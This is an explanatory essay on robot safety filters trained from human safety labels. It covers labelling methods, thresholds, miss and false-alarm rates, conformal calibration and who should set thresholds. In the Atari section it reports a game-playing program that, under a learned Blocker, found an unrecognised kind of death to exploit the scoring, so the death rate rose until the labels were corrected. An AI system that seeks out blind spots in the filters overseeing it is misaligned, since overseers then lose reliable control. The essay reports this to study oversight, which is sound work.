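# Who Sets the Safety Threshold and Who Labels Safety When Robots Learn from Human Judgement

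## How human safety labels come to block a robot's action

Some robots learn from people what counts as safe. A person watches the robot, live or in simulation, and labels its actions as safe or unsafe. Engineers train a model on those labels. The model checks each action the robot is about to take and blocks those that resemble what people labeled unsafe. Roboticists call such a model a safety filter, a program that sits between a robot's controller and its motors and can override the controller.

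Roboticists turn to human judgement when they cannot write down a safety rule. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, give the example of a surgical robot working on soft tissue, where it is hard to express mathematically how the robot may handle the tissue while remaining minimally invasive. They add that safety can be a matter of taste, since one person will tolerate a small drone passing at a speed that bothers another. The people who judge the safety of such robots partly define what "safe" means, so it matters who they are, how strictly the robot applies their judgements, and who is responsible when a judgement proves wrong.

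### From a proposed action to a blocked one

The process runs as follows.

1. The robot's controller proposes an action, such as moving the arm forward.
2. A person judges the action. This person is the *safety instructor*, or safety rater, and the recorded judgement is a *safety label*.
3. Engineers train a *safety function* on the labels. Given a situation and a proposed action, the function returns a number, the *safety score*, with higher meaning safer.
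4. A *threshold* turns the number into a decision. An action that scores below the threshold does not go ahead.
5. A safe action takes the place of the blocked one. The robot may brake, stand still or hand over to a cautious backup controller.

*ILeSiA* (Vanc, Franzese and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that picks up a peg, opens a small door and puts the peg in its place. A camera near the gripper films the work, and a supervisor labels the frames as safe or risky. The model gives each new frame a risk score between 0 and 1, and the arm pauses when the score exceeds 0.5. The score rises for unfamiliar scenes as well as for known faults, so the arm should also pause when a human hand enters the picture for the first time. The supervisor then confirms or rejects the alarm, and the answer becomes a new label.

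Vanc and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because it is the midpoint between the two label values, and they found no benefit in tuning it. The threshold therefore depends on how they coded the labels and was not based on how many accidents would be acceptable.

When a safety filter replaces a robot's action with its own, the robot's task can fail. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) examines this problem in robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The replacement can put the robot in a situation that none of its training demonstrations covered, where the model's next actions become unreliable. Designers therefore want a filter that seldom intervenes. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) states the aim formally: the filter should keep the probability of accepting a hazardous action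 below a level δ, which somebody has to choose, and within that limit refuse as few harmless actions as possible. An action counts as hazardous if the backup controller can no longer bring the robot back to safety after it.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can err by allowing an unsafe action, called a *miss*, or by blocking a safe one, called a *false alarm*. The miss rate is the share of unsafe actions that the filter allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it blocks.

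The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are easy to misread because they apply to groups of very different size. Suppose a robot proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are unsafe. A miss rate of 10% lets 1 unsafe action through and catches the other 9. A false-alarm rate of 2%, though lower, blocks about 200 of the 9,990 safe actions. The robot then stops about 209 times, and a person working beside it would find more than 95% of those stops unnecessary.

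Raising the threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, and lowering it does the reverse. A threshold so high that the robot never moves gives a miss rate of zero. Better labels or a better model can reduce both errors at once. Developers can use labelled data to set a threshold that meets a stated error rate, a procedure known as calibration, but the data do not determine what that rate should be.

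### The Atari experiment

In July 2017, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues ran an early test of the whole chain in *Trial without Error*, using a program that played Atari video games rather than a robot. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, so it learns to avoid a disaster only after causing that disaster or a similar one. The team wanted to prevent all disasters, even during training.

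For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the program chose an action the person considered catastrophic, meaning unacceptable under any circumstances and not just bad play, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty. The computer stored each situation and action with a label showing whether the person had blocked the action. The team then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions, and the Blocker took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

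Saunders and Sastry, two of the paper's authors, acted as the overseers. The team picked only catastrophes that a last-moment change of course could avert. This made labelling about as easy as it can be, because an overseer had to recognise when a catastrophe was about to happen but needed no skill at the game.

They set the threshold by trial. They recommend starting with one so strict that the Blocker stops many harmless actions, then relaxing it until the program can learn the game. (Their network scored danger, so relaxing the threshold meant raising it; with a safety score, it would mean lowering it.) They aimed for no misses, but in practice they decided where to stop by whether the program could still make progress.

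| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | A fixed move, "up" | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on level 1 | The program had to choose again | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

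Without oversight, the program caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. A version that received large penalties for catastrophes, but was not blocked from causing them, caused far fewer but never stopped. In Pong, the team traced this to the program forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone as training continued, so that it had to enter the zone again to relearn it. A filter of this kind therefore has to stay on after training. The Pong Blocker also worked without retraining on other programs, including one the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

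The Blocker at first failed to prevent deaths reliably in Road Runner. A program can score more points in that game by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level, so it could benefit from any kind of death the Blocker failed to recognise. After a long quiet period it found one, in a part of the screen that looked unlike the training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised program. The team spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, and the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. Labelling errors had this large an effect even though the overseers had chosen the catastrophe themselves and the setting was a cartoon game.

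Saunders and colleagues also estimate how much human time the labeling takes. They multiply the time per label by the number of observations per catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, that gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. The total is this low because an untrained program often tries to enter the forbidden zone. Examples of failure take longer to collect as a robot's behavior improves. A program that already avoided the zone would try to enter it about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days.

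### What each form of label leaves open

The Atari overseers in effect judged every action. This is the most precise and most laborious form of label, but it still records only a yes or a no. An overseer might block a move near the Coyote, the character that chases Road Runner, because of distance, speed or direction, and training needs many examples to determine which. Saunders and colleagues suggest that overseers could also explain their labels, which would take even more labour.

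People can also label safety with less effort by stopping a run. In the work of Feldman and colleagues, a person watches a robot's runs and ends any that become unsafe. The state at which the person ends a run becomes an unsafe example. A new state's safety score is its distance from the nearest unsafe example, and a warning sounds when that distance is at or below the threshold. The warning can also switch the robot to a backup mode. Feldman and colleagues designed the method for very few unsafe examples, about 25.

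One person may stop a run at the moment of collision and another as soon as a collision looks likely, so Feldman and colleagues note that the learned region will reflect the rater's level of caution. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek, 2023) treats a stop as evidence of the danger the rater expects, given how the rater thinks the robot will continue, and its model has settings for cautious and bold raters. It also counts the absence of a stop as a judgement of "safe", although a rater who looked away for a moment would leave the same record.

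Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a stop is worth. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared several kinds of feedback for teaching a robot a reward function, a full account of what it should aim for. They treated a stop as a preference for halting at that point over carrying on. Each preference rules out some of the possible reward functions. With five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most and stops the fewest. With unlimited feedback, comparisons between runs did best, and stops still came last because each one concerns only its own run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also recommends stops only as a supplement to other feedback. Both conclusions are about learning everything a person wants from a robot. A safety function only has to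 separate the acceptable from the unacceptable, and stops may well be enough for that, since Feldman and colleagues report that their method made a drone controller safer in 30 test flights across six navigation tasks.

The rater can also give a single label to a whole stretch of behaviour. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) show the rater a run, cut it into segments and ask for one label per segment. The rater marks a segment unsafe if anything in it was unsafe. This saves labour, but the label doesn't show which moment was unsafe.

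Chirra and colleagues give every moment the label of its segment and then count. If a situation turns up S times in segments marked safe and U times in segments marked unsafe, its safety score is S / (S + U), and the method treats it as unsafe when the score is below one half. If a robot passes through a harmless doorway 30 times in safe segments and 50 times in segments that end with it hitting a table, the doorway scores 30/80, or about 0.38, and is wrongly treated as unsafe. The table collision never occurs in a segment marked safe, so it correctly scores zero. The function errs only by overstating danger. Chirra and colleagues prove that this bias is certain to disappear only when each segment is a single step long, which brings back the labour that longer segments were meant to save.

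They used the learned function to train the robot's controller rather than to block its actions, but a filter trained on the same labels would inherit the same bias and raise false alarms. In their experiments, the right segment length depended on the task. The driving simulations required labels for single steps, because an untrained driver was so bad that every longer segment would have been labelled unsafe. On most of the other tasks, one label for a whole episode was enough. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, the method reached roughly 80% of the performance of the best comparison program that knew the true safety costs.

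However, all of these labels came from a script that knew the right answers, and the one-sided error depends on their accuracy. If a human rater overlooks a dangerous moment and labels it safe, the function can also understate danger. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback is often noisy and that the method needs to be tested with real people.

In *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Prabhakar and Billard (2021) ask for even less. Users, who might be steering a powered wheelchair, give one verdict on each entire demonstration. The method then treats as safe any part of a failed demonstration that also appears in a successful one. In a simple simulation with one obstacle, it located the obstacle from a mix of successful and failed runs, without anyone marking the point of collision. It also rated one open area as less safe because too few successful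 runs had crossed it. The work was preliminary, and tests on a real wheelchair were only planned.

### Physical and perceived safety

Raters and engineers often mean different things by "unsafe", although everything up to this point assumes they mean the same thing. *Physical safety* concerns the harm a robot is likely to do to someone's body, which engineers estimate from distance, speed and force. *Perceived safety* is how safe people feel or judge the robot to be. In *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction*, Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues (2023) call physical safety necessary but not sufficient for people and robots to interact safely.

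In *Integrating Perceptions*, Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025) measured how safe people considered a robot built to carry casualties. Of the 61 participants, 31 rode on the robot and 30 stood along its route. Both groups experienced the same robot in the same three driving modes. On a seven-point scale of general safety, bystanders rated it 5.46 on average and riders 4.23. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference in risk, since only riders can fall off. Even so, a safety function trained on one group's labels would differ from one trained on the other's.

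People mix the two kinds of safety when they explain their judgements. *Robots in the City* (2026) asked respondents to judge the safety of streets with robots. One man thought a delivery robot was unlikely to injure anybody, but he would not feel safe meeting a humanoid at night because it might malfunction. Another felt that a robot on a narrow road was in the way. A woman in her fifties said only that humanoid robots do not feel familiar yet.

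Physical safety also requires choosing a standard. In *An energy-centric perspective on safety for physical human-robot interaction under ISO guidelines*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain that the international limits on contact between robots and people are based on the forces and pressures that people can tolerate as pain, which are lower than those that cause even mild injury. They ask whether safety should mean preventing injury or, more broadly, avoiding pain and discomfort.

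A filter's error rates depend on whether "safe" means that a person won't be injured or that she feels safe. Suppose a robot drives quickly past a woman, too far away to touch her, and she labels the pass unsafe because it startled her. If the filter blocks the next such pass, the block is a false alarm under the injury standard but correct under the standard of feeling safe. A developer's reported false-alarm rate of 2% therefore means little unless it is clear which standard applies. The labels alone can't show this, because "unsafe" looks the same in the data either way.

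### Three separate decisions

When human safety labels are used to block a robot's action, different people could supply the labels, set the threshold, and answer for the result. In *Trial without Error*, one small team labelled the actions and set the threshold. In Vanc and colleagues' work, a supervisor at the robot supplied the labels and the developers fixed the threshold at 0.5. Feldman and colleagues had a labeller stop the runs and let a user specify what share of unsafe runs the warning system may miss.

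Labelling and setting the threshold also require different abilities. A good labeller notices danger early and judges it consistently. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh possible injuries against work left undone, and watching the robot more closely will not settle how much weight each should get.

In the Atari games, failing to block an unsafe action meant only that a game character lost a life, so the question of who was responsible hardly arose. On a pavement or in a hospital ward, the same failure can injure someone who gave no labels and had no say in the threshold. The blame might then fall on the rater who labelled a similar action safe, the developer who set the threshold, or the *deployer*, the organisation or person that put the robot to use there.

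## The view that developers should set the threshold by a stated error rate

Developers are the first candidates for setting the threshold because they have almost everything needed to predict its effects. They have the labelled data, the model and the test equipment, so they can try each possible threshold on recorded actions and count the misses and false alarms. A person standing beside the robot sees an occasional stop or near miss, and can't tell from these how often the filter fails.

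On this view, before release the developer should name an error rate (for instance, that the filter lets through at most 5% of unsafe actions), choose a threshold that achieves it, and show the result on fresh data. Anyone with the same robot can then repeat the test and disprove the claim if it is false. Saunders and colleagues instead loosened their threshold until the program could learn its game, without stating an error rate that others could check.

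### The cost rule

A threshold weighs the cost of one error against the cost of the other. Let p be the probability that a proposed action is unsafe, C_m the cost of a miss and C_f the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the action has an expected cost of p × C_m, since harm follows only if the action is unsafe. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f, since a block is a mistake only if the action was safe. Blocking is cheaper when

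p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f,

which rearranges to

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1/100, and the filter should block any action with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. If the safety score is the probability that the action is safe, 1 − p, the filter should block any action that scores below 0.99. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the filter should block actions with p above 0.1, or a score below 0.90.

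Two developers who agree on every fact about a robot can therefore disagree about whether to block an action with a 5% chance of being unsafe. A developer using the first ratio would block it, while one using the second would allow it. Whoever sets the cost ratio also sets the threshold, and any threshold implies a cost ratio. If the score used by Vanc and colleagues is a probability, their midpoint threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss is no worse than a needless pause.

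The rule relies on two assumptions that may not hold for a real robot. The first is that the score is a true probability, so that one in a hundred actions scored 0.99 is unsafe. Training a network on labels does not ensure this. The second is that the replacement action is harmless, which is doubtful if the robot brakes while carrying something heavy down a ramp.

The developer's knowledge of the system helps with p, but much less with the ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, because those harms fall on different people. A miss mostly hurts whoever is in the robot's way, while a false alarm takes up the owner's working time and makes the developer's product look overcautious. This is the main weakness of the developer's claim to set the threshold, and better statistics do not remove it.

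### From a stated miss rate to a cut-off

A developer who does not trust the scores as probabilities can still use them to rank actions from most to least dangerous. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns such a ranking into a cut-off with a known error rate. Feldman and colleagues apply it to the runs that a person stopped as unsafe. If the person stopped N runs, the developer has N unsafe states and proceeds as follows.

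1. For each unsafe state, measure the distance to the nearest other unsafe state.
2. Sort the N distances from smallest to largest.
3. Compute the rank k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉, where e is the miss rate the developer wants to state and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the k-th distance as the threshold. The alarm sounds whenever the robot comes within that distance of a known unsafe state.

The method works because, if the next unsafe state comes from the same source as the first N, its distance is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking. So it falls at or below the k-th distance with a probability of at least k/(N + 1), and rounding k up makes that at least 1 − e.

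With 19 unsafe states and a stated miss rate of 10%, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. The threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 distances, and a new unsafe state falls within it at least 18 times in 20. With 9 unsafe states and a stated miss rate of 5%, the rank is 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There are only 9 distances, so the method gives no finite threshold, and the developer could guarantee the stated rate only by sounding the alarm everywhere.

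The theorem that Feldman and colleagues prove keeps this limit and lets the developer compute the threshold once, using every unsafe example both to build the score and to calibrate it. The standard procedure would insert each new state into the data set and recompute the distances while the robot is moving. Feldman and colleagues show that the distances among the stored states are enough. Adding the new state could only shorten those distances, so leaving it out can only make the threshold more cautious.

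However, the theorem requires that k be no larger than N, so e must be at least 1/(N + 1). Nine examples support a stated rate of 10% at best. A rate of 5% requires 19 examples, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. Each example is a run that somebody watched go wrong. Developers whose robots seldom fail may therefore have the most trouble proving a low miss rate.

Small samples also make the alarm stricter than it needs to be. Feldman and colleagues prove that, for an ordinary distance measure, the alarm catches on average at most 1 − e + 2/(N + 1) of unsafe states, where e is the stated miss rate and N is the number of examples. If e is 10%, the average share caught is between 90% and 100% with 19 examples, and between 90% and 91% with 199.

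The guarantee for single states also applies to whole runs. An unsafe run ends at the state where the person would have stopped it, so if that state sets off the alarm, the run came with a warning. If the robot becomes unsafe in a share b of its runs, at most e × b of all runs become unsafe without a warning. The developer can use this bound to choose e. For example, if a robot becomes unsafe in 52% of its runs and the developer wants at most 5% of all runs to become unsafe without a warning, e can be at most 0.05/0.52, or about 0.096.

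### The drone tests

Feldman and colleagues first tested the warning system on a simulated drone whose controller had no information about four obstacles in the room. The drone collided in 52% of the demonstration flights. They calibrated the alarm on 25 collisions for a stated miss rate of 20%. In 50 test flights, the alarm went off in time to prevent any collisions. Across 20 repeats of the procedure, each with new data and 500 test flights, the share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within the stated limit.

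The second test used a drone that steers by camera through a gate. One author watched replays of 200 simulated flights and ended 45 that seemed unlikely to make it through. The team tried several ways of condensing the images before measuring distances between them, and the average miss rate stayed below the stated rate with each method.

When the team made the alarm switch the first drone to a backup controller, which steers it back towards earlier safe flights, collisions fell from 52% to 14% at a stated miss rate of 10%. Three alternative methods left collision rates of 30% to 50%. Collisions should have fallen to about 5% if the backup had always worked, but the theorem only limits how often the alarm fails to sound and does not cover what the backup controller does. Over 20 repetitions, however, the collision rate came close to the theoretical limit.

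For the flights with a real drone, an author watched 100 simulated flights and stopped 52, and the team set e at 0.096 to aim for a 5% failure rate. In the 30 real flights, the drone stayed higher above a table and no longer flew through a ladder. It occasionally crossed the cut-off, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulator and the real drone. Thirty flights are too few to confirm a 5% rate, because even thirty without a failure would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

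### Which error gets the guarantee

A developer who promises an error rate must first decide which kind of error to limit. Feldman and colleagues limit misses, because they want an alarm that goes off when the human observer would have stepped in. They can limit misses because they let the robot fail in simulation, where failures do no damage.

Many developers of robot monitors limit false alarms instead. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe FIPER, a monitor for robots that learn tasks by imitating people. It raises an alarm when the camera images look unfamiliar and the robot's planned actions are also unusually scattered. They calibrate it on 10 to 50 successful runs and no failures, because making a robot fail on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and because robots can fail in too many ways in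 the real world to collect examples of them all. This guarantees that a successful run under familiar conditions will set off an alarm with at most the stated probability. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover how well the monitor recognises failures.

Römer and colleagues averaged their results over stated false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. With one type of threshold that carries the guarantee, the monitor missed 28% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs. That false-alarm rate exceeds the stated range, probably because the tests included altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. With another type, which has no guarantee, the monitor missed only 9% of failures but raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. A developer who insisted on a provable rate would therefore have had to accept three times as many misses. Römer and colleagues preferred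 the threshold without the guarantee because it did best on their measure of early and accurate prediction.

In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) also limits false alarms, partly for practical reasons. Before deploying a robot, developers test it where they expect it to do well, so they already have successful runs. A low false-alarm rate also means an alarm probably signals a real failure. Agia adds that a guarantee on detecting failures would require failed runs as well.

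Agia's monitor compares each plan the robot makes with its previous one. A robot that plans to pass an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again is behaving erratically. The monitor adds up these contradictions over the run and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 95% of the sums from successful runs. It caught 99% of erratic failures by a simulated robot closing a box. It caught only 44% of failures in which the robot carried on smoothly, for instance while putting an object in the wrong place. In both cases, the threshold was set to allow about 5% false alarms. Adding a vision-language model that watched for progress on the task raised the 44% to 93%, but it also raised the false alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

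Some published rates are also looser than they appear. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) calibrate on successful demonstrations for much the same reasons, but call their stated level approximate because they leave out a correction for small samples. That correction is the "+ 1" in the rank formula above. Without it, 9 examples and a target of 5% give a rank of 9, which provides a usable threshold, but that threshold supports a rate of 10% rather than the 5% target.

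Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, argue that the miss rate matters more than the false-alarm rate wherever a single failure could injure someone. They treat the miss rate as the safety measure and the false-alarm rate as an operating cost. Their method sets limits on both and gives no threshold if the monitor cannot meet them together, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the target. The developer then learns before release that the monitor is not good enough. A guarantee on only one error rate cannot show this, because any monitor can meet a limit on one error if there is no limit on the other.

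### What the stated rate leaves out

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, but each developer collects only one. For the common variant that sets some examples aside for calibration, statisticians know how much the true miss rate varies from one set to another. With 19 such examples and a stated miss rate of 10%, the true miss rate has a 42% chance of exceeding 10% and an 8% chance of exceeding 20%. Feldman and colleagues saw a similar spread in 1,000 simulated repetitions with 30 examples, and a narrower spread with 60 and 120.

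Podolinsky and colleagues found the same thing with false alarms. Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs, even on tasks included in the calibration. This is consistent with their guarantee, which applies to the average across calibrations, so many individual calibrations can miss the target. Podolinsky and colleagues instead require 90% confidence that the particular threshold in use meets both targets. Whenever their method gave a threshold, both targets held on the tasks included in the calibration. A developer who wants to state an error rate for one product should give this stronger guarantee, which requires more data or a better monitor.

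The stated rate also measures agreement with the labeller, not protection from harm. In the gate experiment, "unsafe" meant that one author thought the drone would miss the gate, which is a task failure whether or not anyone is hurt. In the real flights, it partly meant that the same author thought the drone was passing too close above a table. Suppose a labeller recognises only 80% of the truly dangerous states, and the filter catches 90% of those but none of the rest. The developer can correctly report a miss rate of 10%, although the filter catches only 72% of the truly dangerous states. Further calibration on the same labels would not reveal the gap.

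### How much safe behaviour a low miss rate blocks

The conformal guarantee on misses holds for any score, even one unrelated to danger. A filter using such a score can still catch 90% of unsafe actions by blocking about 90% of all actions. A buyer therefore learns little from the miss rate alone about whether the robot will get anything done.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured this drawback in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* in November 2026. In their simulation, a program steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block placed at random. The program plans with a world model, a network that condenses camera images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The safety filter rejects an action if the ball seems likely to hit a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards. The simulator supplied the labels,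 so human error did not affect them.

They compared three designs. In the first, the filter works from the planner's numbers. In the second, it does the same, but training on safety labels also shapes those numbers. In the third, the filter has a separate network for reading the images, trained only on safety labels. The table gives the share of safe actions that each design blocked.

| Stated miss rate | Planner's own numbers | Planner also trained on safety labels | Separate safety network |
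|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 10.9% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 19.6% | 11.4% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 20.5% |
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 64.3% | 28.0% |

From these figures, a developer can calculate how many more safe actions are blocked for each miss prevented. About 17% of the recorded actions were unsafe, so 10,000 actions contain roughly 1,700 unsafe and 8,300 safe ones. With the first design, lowering the miss rate from 5% to 2% prevents about 50 misses and blocks about 890 more safe actions, or 18 per miss prevented. That ratio rises to about 50 for the step from 2% to 1%, and to about 165 for the step from 1% to 0.2%. By the cost rule, a developer who goes from 2% to 1% is treating a miss as at least 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With the separate safety network, the same step blocks only about 22 more safe actions per miss prevented.

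The number of needless blocks per prevented miss also depends on how rare unsafe actions are. If one action in a thousand were unsafe and the first filter's error rates stayed the same, lowering the miss rate from 2% to 1% would add about 10,000 needless blocks for each miss prevented. Few owners would put up with that, and the filter gives no protection once the owner switches it off.

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended against a wall and 11% against the block. The first filter, calibrated to a 2% miss rate, nearly eliminated the collisions but cut the goals reached to 39%, because the ball kept braking and ran out of time. With the separate safety network, the planner again reached 72% of the goals, and only 6% of episodes ended against a wall and 1% against the block. Changing the threshold could not have produced this result,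 which came from a better design.

The reason is what each filter can distinguish. Mootz and colleagues sorted similar situations and actions into groups and measured the share of safe actions that were in a group with an unsafe one. They prove that a filter that treats all actions in a group alike must block at least that share of the safe actions to block every recorded unsafe one. The share was 96% to 97% for the planner's own numbers and 44% to 46% for the separate network. The trained filters in the table did better than these figures because they could also distinguish actions within a group.

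The planner's numbers contained no information about the block, although the camera showed it clearly. The team built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block sat, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The first filter classified both scenes in every pair the same way. It still met its overall target miss rate of 2%, because most hazards were walls, but it let through 15% of the hazards that the block caused. With the separate network, the filter let through 3%. A developer could thus truthfully state a miss rate of 2% for a filter that cannot detect one kind of obstacle. Stating the rate separately for each important kind of hazard would expose the problem, but each kind would then need its own set of failures for calibration.

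A robot that pours from bottles shows the same trade-off. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) calibrated two filters on 50 recorded spills to a failure rate of 12%. Both came close to that rate with full bottles, so a developer could have advertised the same safety figure for either. But with an empty bottle, which cannot spill, the filter that relied on a colour camera alone allowed only 18% of pours, while the one whose model used additional kinds of sensor data allowed 60%.

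### When conditions change after calibration

All of these guarantees depend on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases. Statisticians call this condition exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. It can fail when the robot moves to a new building, its motor wears or it encounters a different crowd.

Feldman and colleagues tested this by changing where a simulated drone started, which changed the obstacles it tended to hit. They set the miss rate at 5%. When the calibration data included collisions from both halves of the room, even in a ratio of one to three, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the drone later started in either half. When the data came from only one half, the miss rate rose as flights from the other half became more common. If a tenth of future failures are of a kind missing from the data and the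 filter misses all of them, a miss rate of 5% becomes 14.5%. A developer can therefore rely on the stated rate when the frequency of known failures changes, but not when new kinds of failure appear.

Installing the filter can change the conditions. When Feldman and colleagues made the drone's controller treat the suspected danger zone as a forbidden area throughout the flight, 32% of flights still collided, now mostly at the corners of obstacles. The controller had steered around the known failures and into others that were not in the data. Their backup controller avoids much of this problem because the original controller flies the drone until an alarm. Mootz and colleagues have a related gap, because they calibrated the filter on random actions but then used it on planned ones. They leave extending their guarantee to planned actions for future work.

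The simplest reply is to calibrate again. Feldman and colleagues describe a running check on whether each new unsafe case still fits the old ones, which developers can use to decide when to start a new data set. The same idea can reveal that two labellers disagree. But a new data set requires new failures, and the developer has no valid guarantee until enough of them have accumulated. Podolinsky and colleagues tested a stricter method with one target for false alarms and another for catching failures early. On familiar tasks, it met both targets in every run that produced a threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in only 40% to 86% of those runs and the early-detection target in 57% to 90%. Ordinary conformal thresholds met the false-alarm target on new tasks in at most 21% of runs. The stricter method's performance fell less, but neither method could guarantee its error rates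 on tasks outside its calibration data.

Adaptive methods move the threshold while the robot works. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, argue that a fixed threshold is unreliable because a learned safety score is least accurate in situations that were rare in training. Their filter predicts how safe an action will be, subtracts a margin for error, and compares the prediction with a new estimate one step later. The margin depends on a running value a, which changes after every step by the rule

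new a = old a + λ × (target error rate − error),

where the error is 1 if the outcome was worse than the prediction minus its margin, and 0 otherwise. The lower a falls, the wider the margin. With a target of 10% and a step size λ of 0.05, each error lowers a by 0.045 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is wrong. In two simulated navigation tasks, the adaptive filter had fewer safety violations than a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions.

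This guarantee does not assume that the future resembles the past, but it is weaker in other ways. It applies only over the long run. With the numbers above and a starting value of 0.1, the theorem allows the error rate to be off by 19 percentage points after 100 steps and 0.19 points after 10,000, so it offers little to someone who meets the robot in its first minutes in a new building. The filter also checks its predictions against its own later estimates of safety, not against actual injuries, so an obstacle that its model cannot represent may never register as an error. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee "soft" and note that they do not certify the backup controller as safe. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) takes a similar approach, making the filter more cautious as the world model's predictions drift away from what the robot observes.

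The standard adaptive rule also reacts the same way to a near miss and a catastrophe. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this "severity-blindness". In its version of the rule, a wrong prediction that leads to no violation still counts as 1, but one that leads to a violation counts as 1 + β × severity, with severity on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is 10, a violation of severity 0.8 counts nine times as much as a harmless error, and the filter tightens accordingly. Wu and colleagues prove long-run limits on both the frequency of violations and their average cost. This brings the cost rule back into calibration and raises the question of who supplies the costs, because someone has to choose β, the two limits and a formula that gives each violation a severity score.

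The research papers mostly assign such choices to an unnamed "user", meaning whoever applies the method. The stated rates differ widely between experiments: 2% when the filters steered the ball through the maze, 12% for the pouring robot and 20% in the first drone test. Römer and colleagues average over ten settings because they think no single one is best in general. Developers have the expertise to keep to a stated rate, at least under familiar conditions, and to show how many actions are blocked as a result. But choosing the rate requires a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, on which they have no special authority.

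Developers can leave part of that judgement to users and still calibrate the threshold. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user shows the robot a picture of a situation to avoid, and the filter adapts to it while the robot is in use. A calibrated threshold determines how closely a scene must resemble the picture to count as a failure, so whoever calibrates it still decides how widely the robot applies the user's choice.

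## The view that the people near the robot should decide

The people a robot can hurt have a claim that developers lack to set its threshold, because the injuries happen to them. The costs of a miss and of a false alarm in the cost rule also vary from person to person. A woman whose robot hands her coffee every morning knows how much a scald would matter to her and how much she minds a needless pause, which the developer can only guess.

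In *User-specific, Adaptable Safety Controllers Facilitate User Adoption in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Prabhakar and Billard (2022) propose a personal safety filter for each user, on top of the usual protection against collisions and injuries. They compare robots to cars, where some passengers want slow, careful driving and others lose patience with it. People will likewise stop using a robot that seems too reckless or too timid for them.

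Tolerance also depends on the task. A person may feel differently about a robot arm pouring water than about one wiping a table, so Prabhakar and Billard want a robot with several jobs to have a separate filter for each. They also expect people to accept more risk as they get used to a robot. In their example, a robot tosses objects to a user, who at first labels slow throws safe and fast ones unsafe. Once she trusts the robot, she relabels the fast throws as safe, and the safety function is retrained on the same recordings with her new labels. To save her time, the robot could ask only about throws near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where she is most likely to have changed her mind. Prabhakar and Billard propose all this but did not test it.

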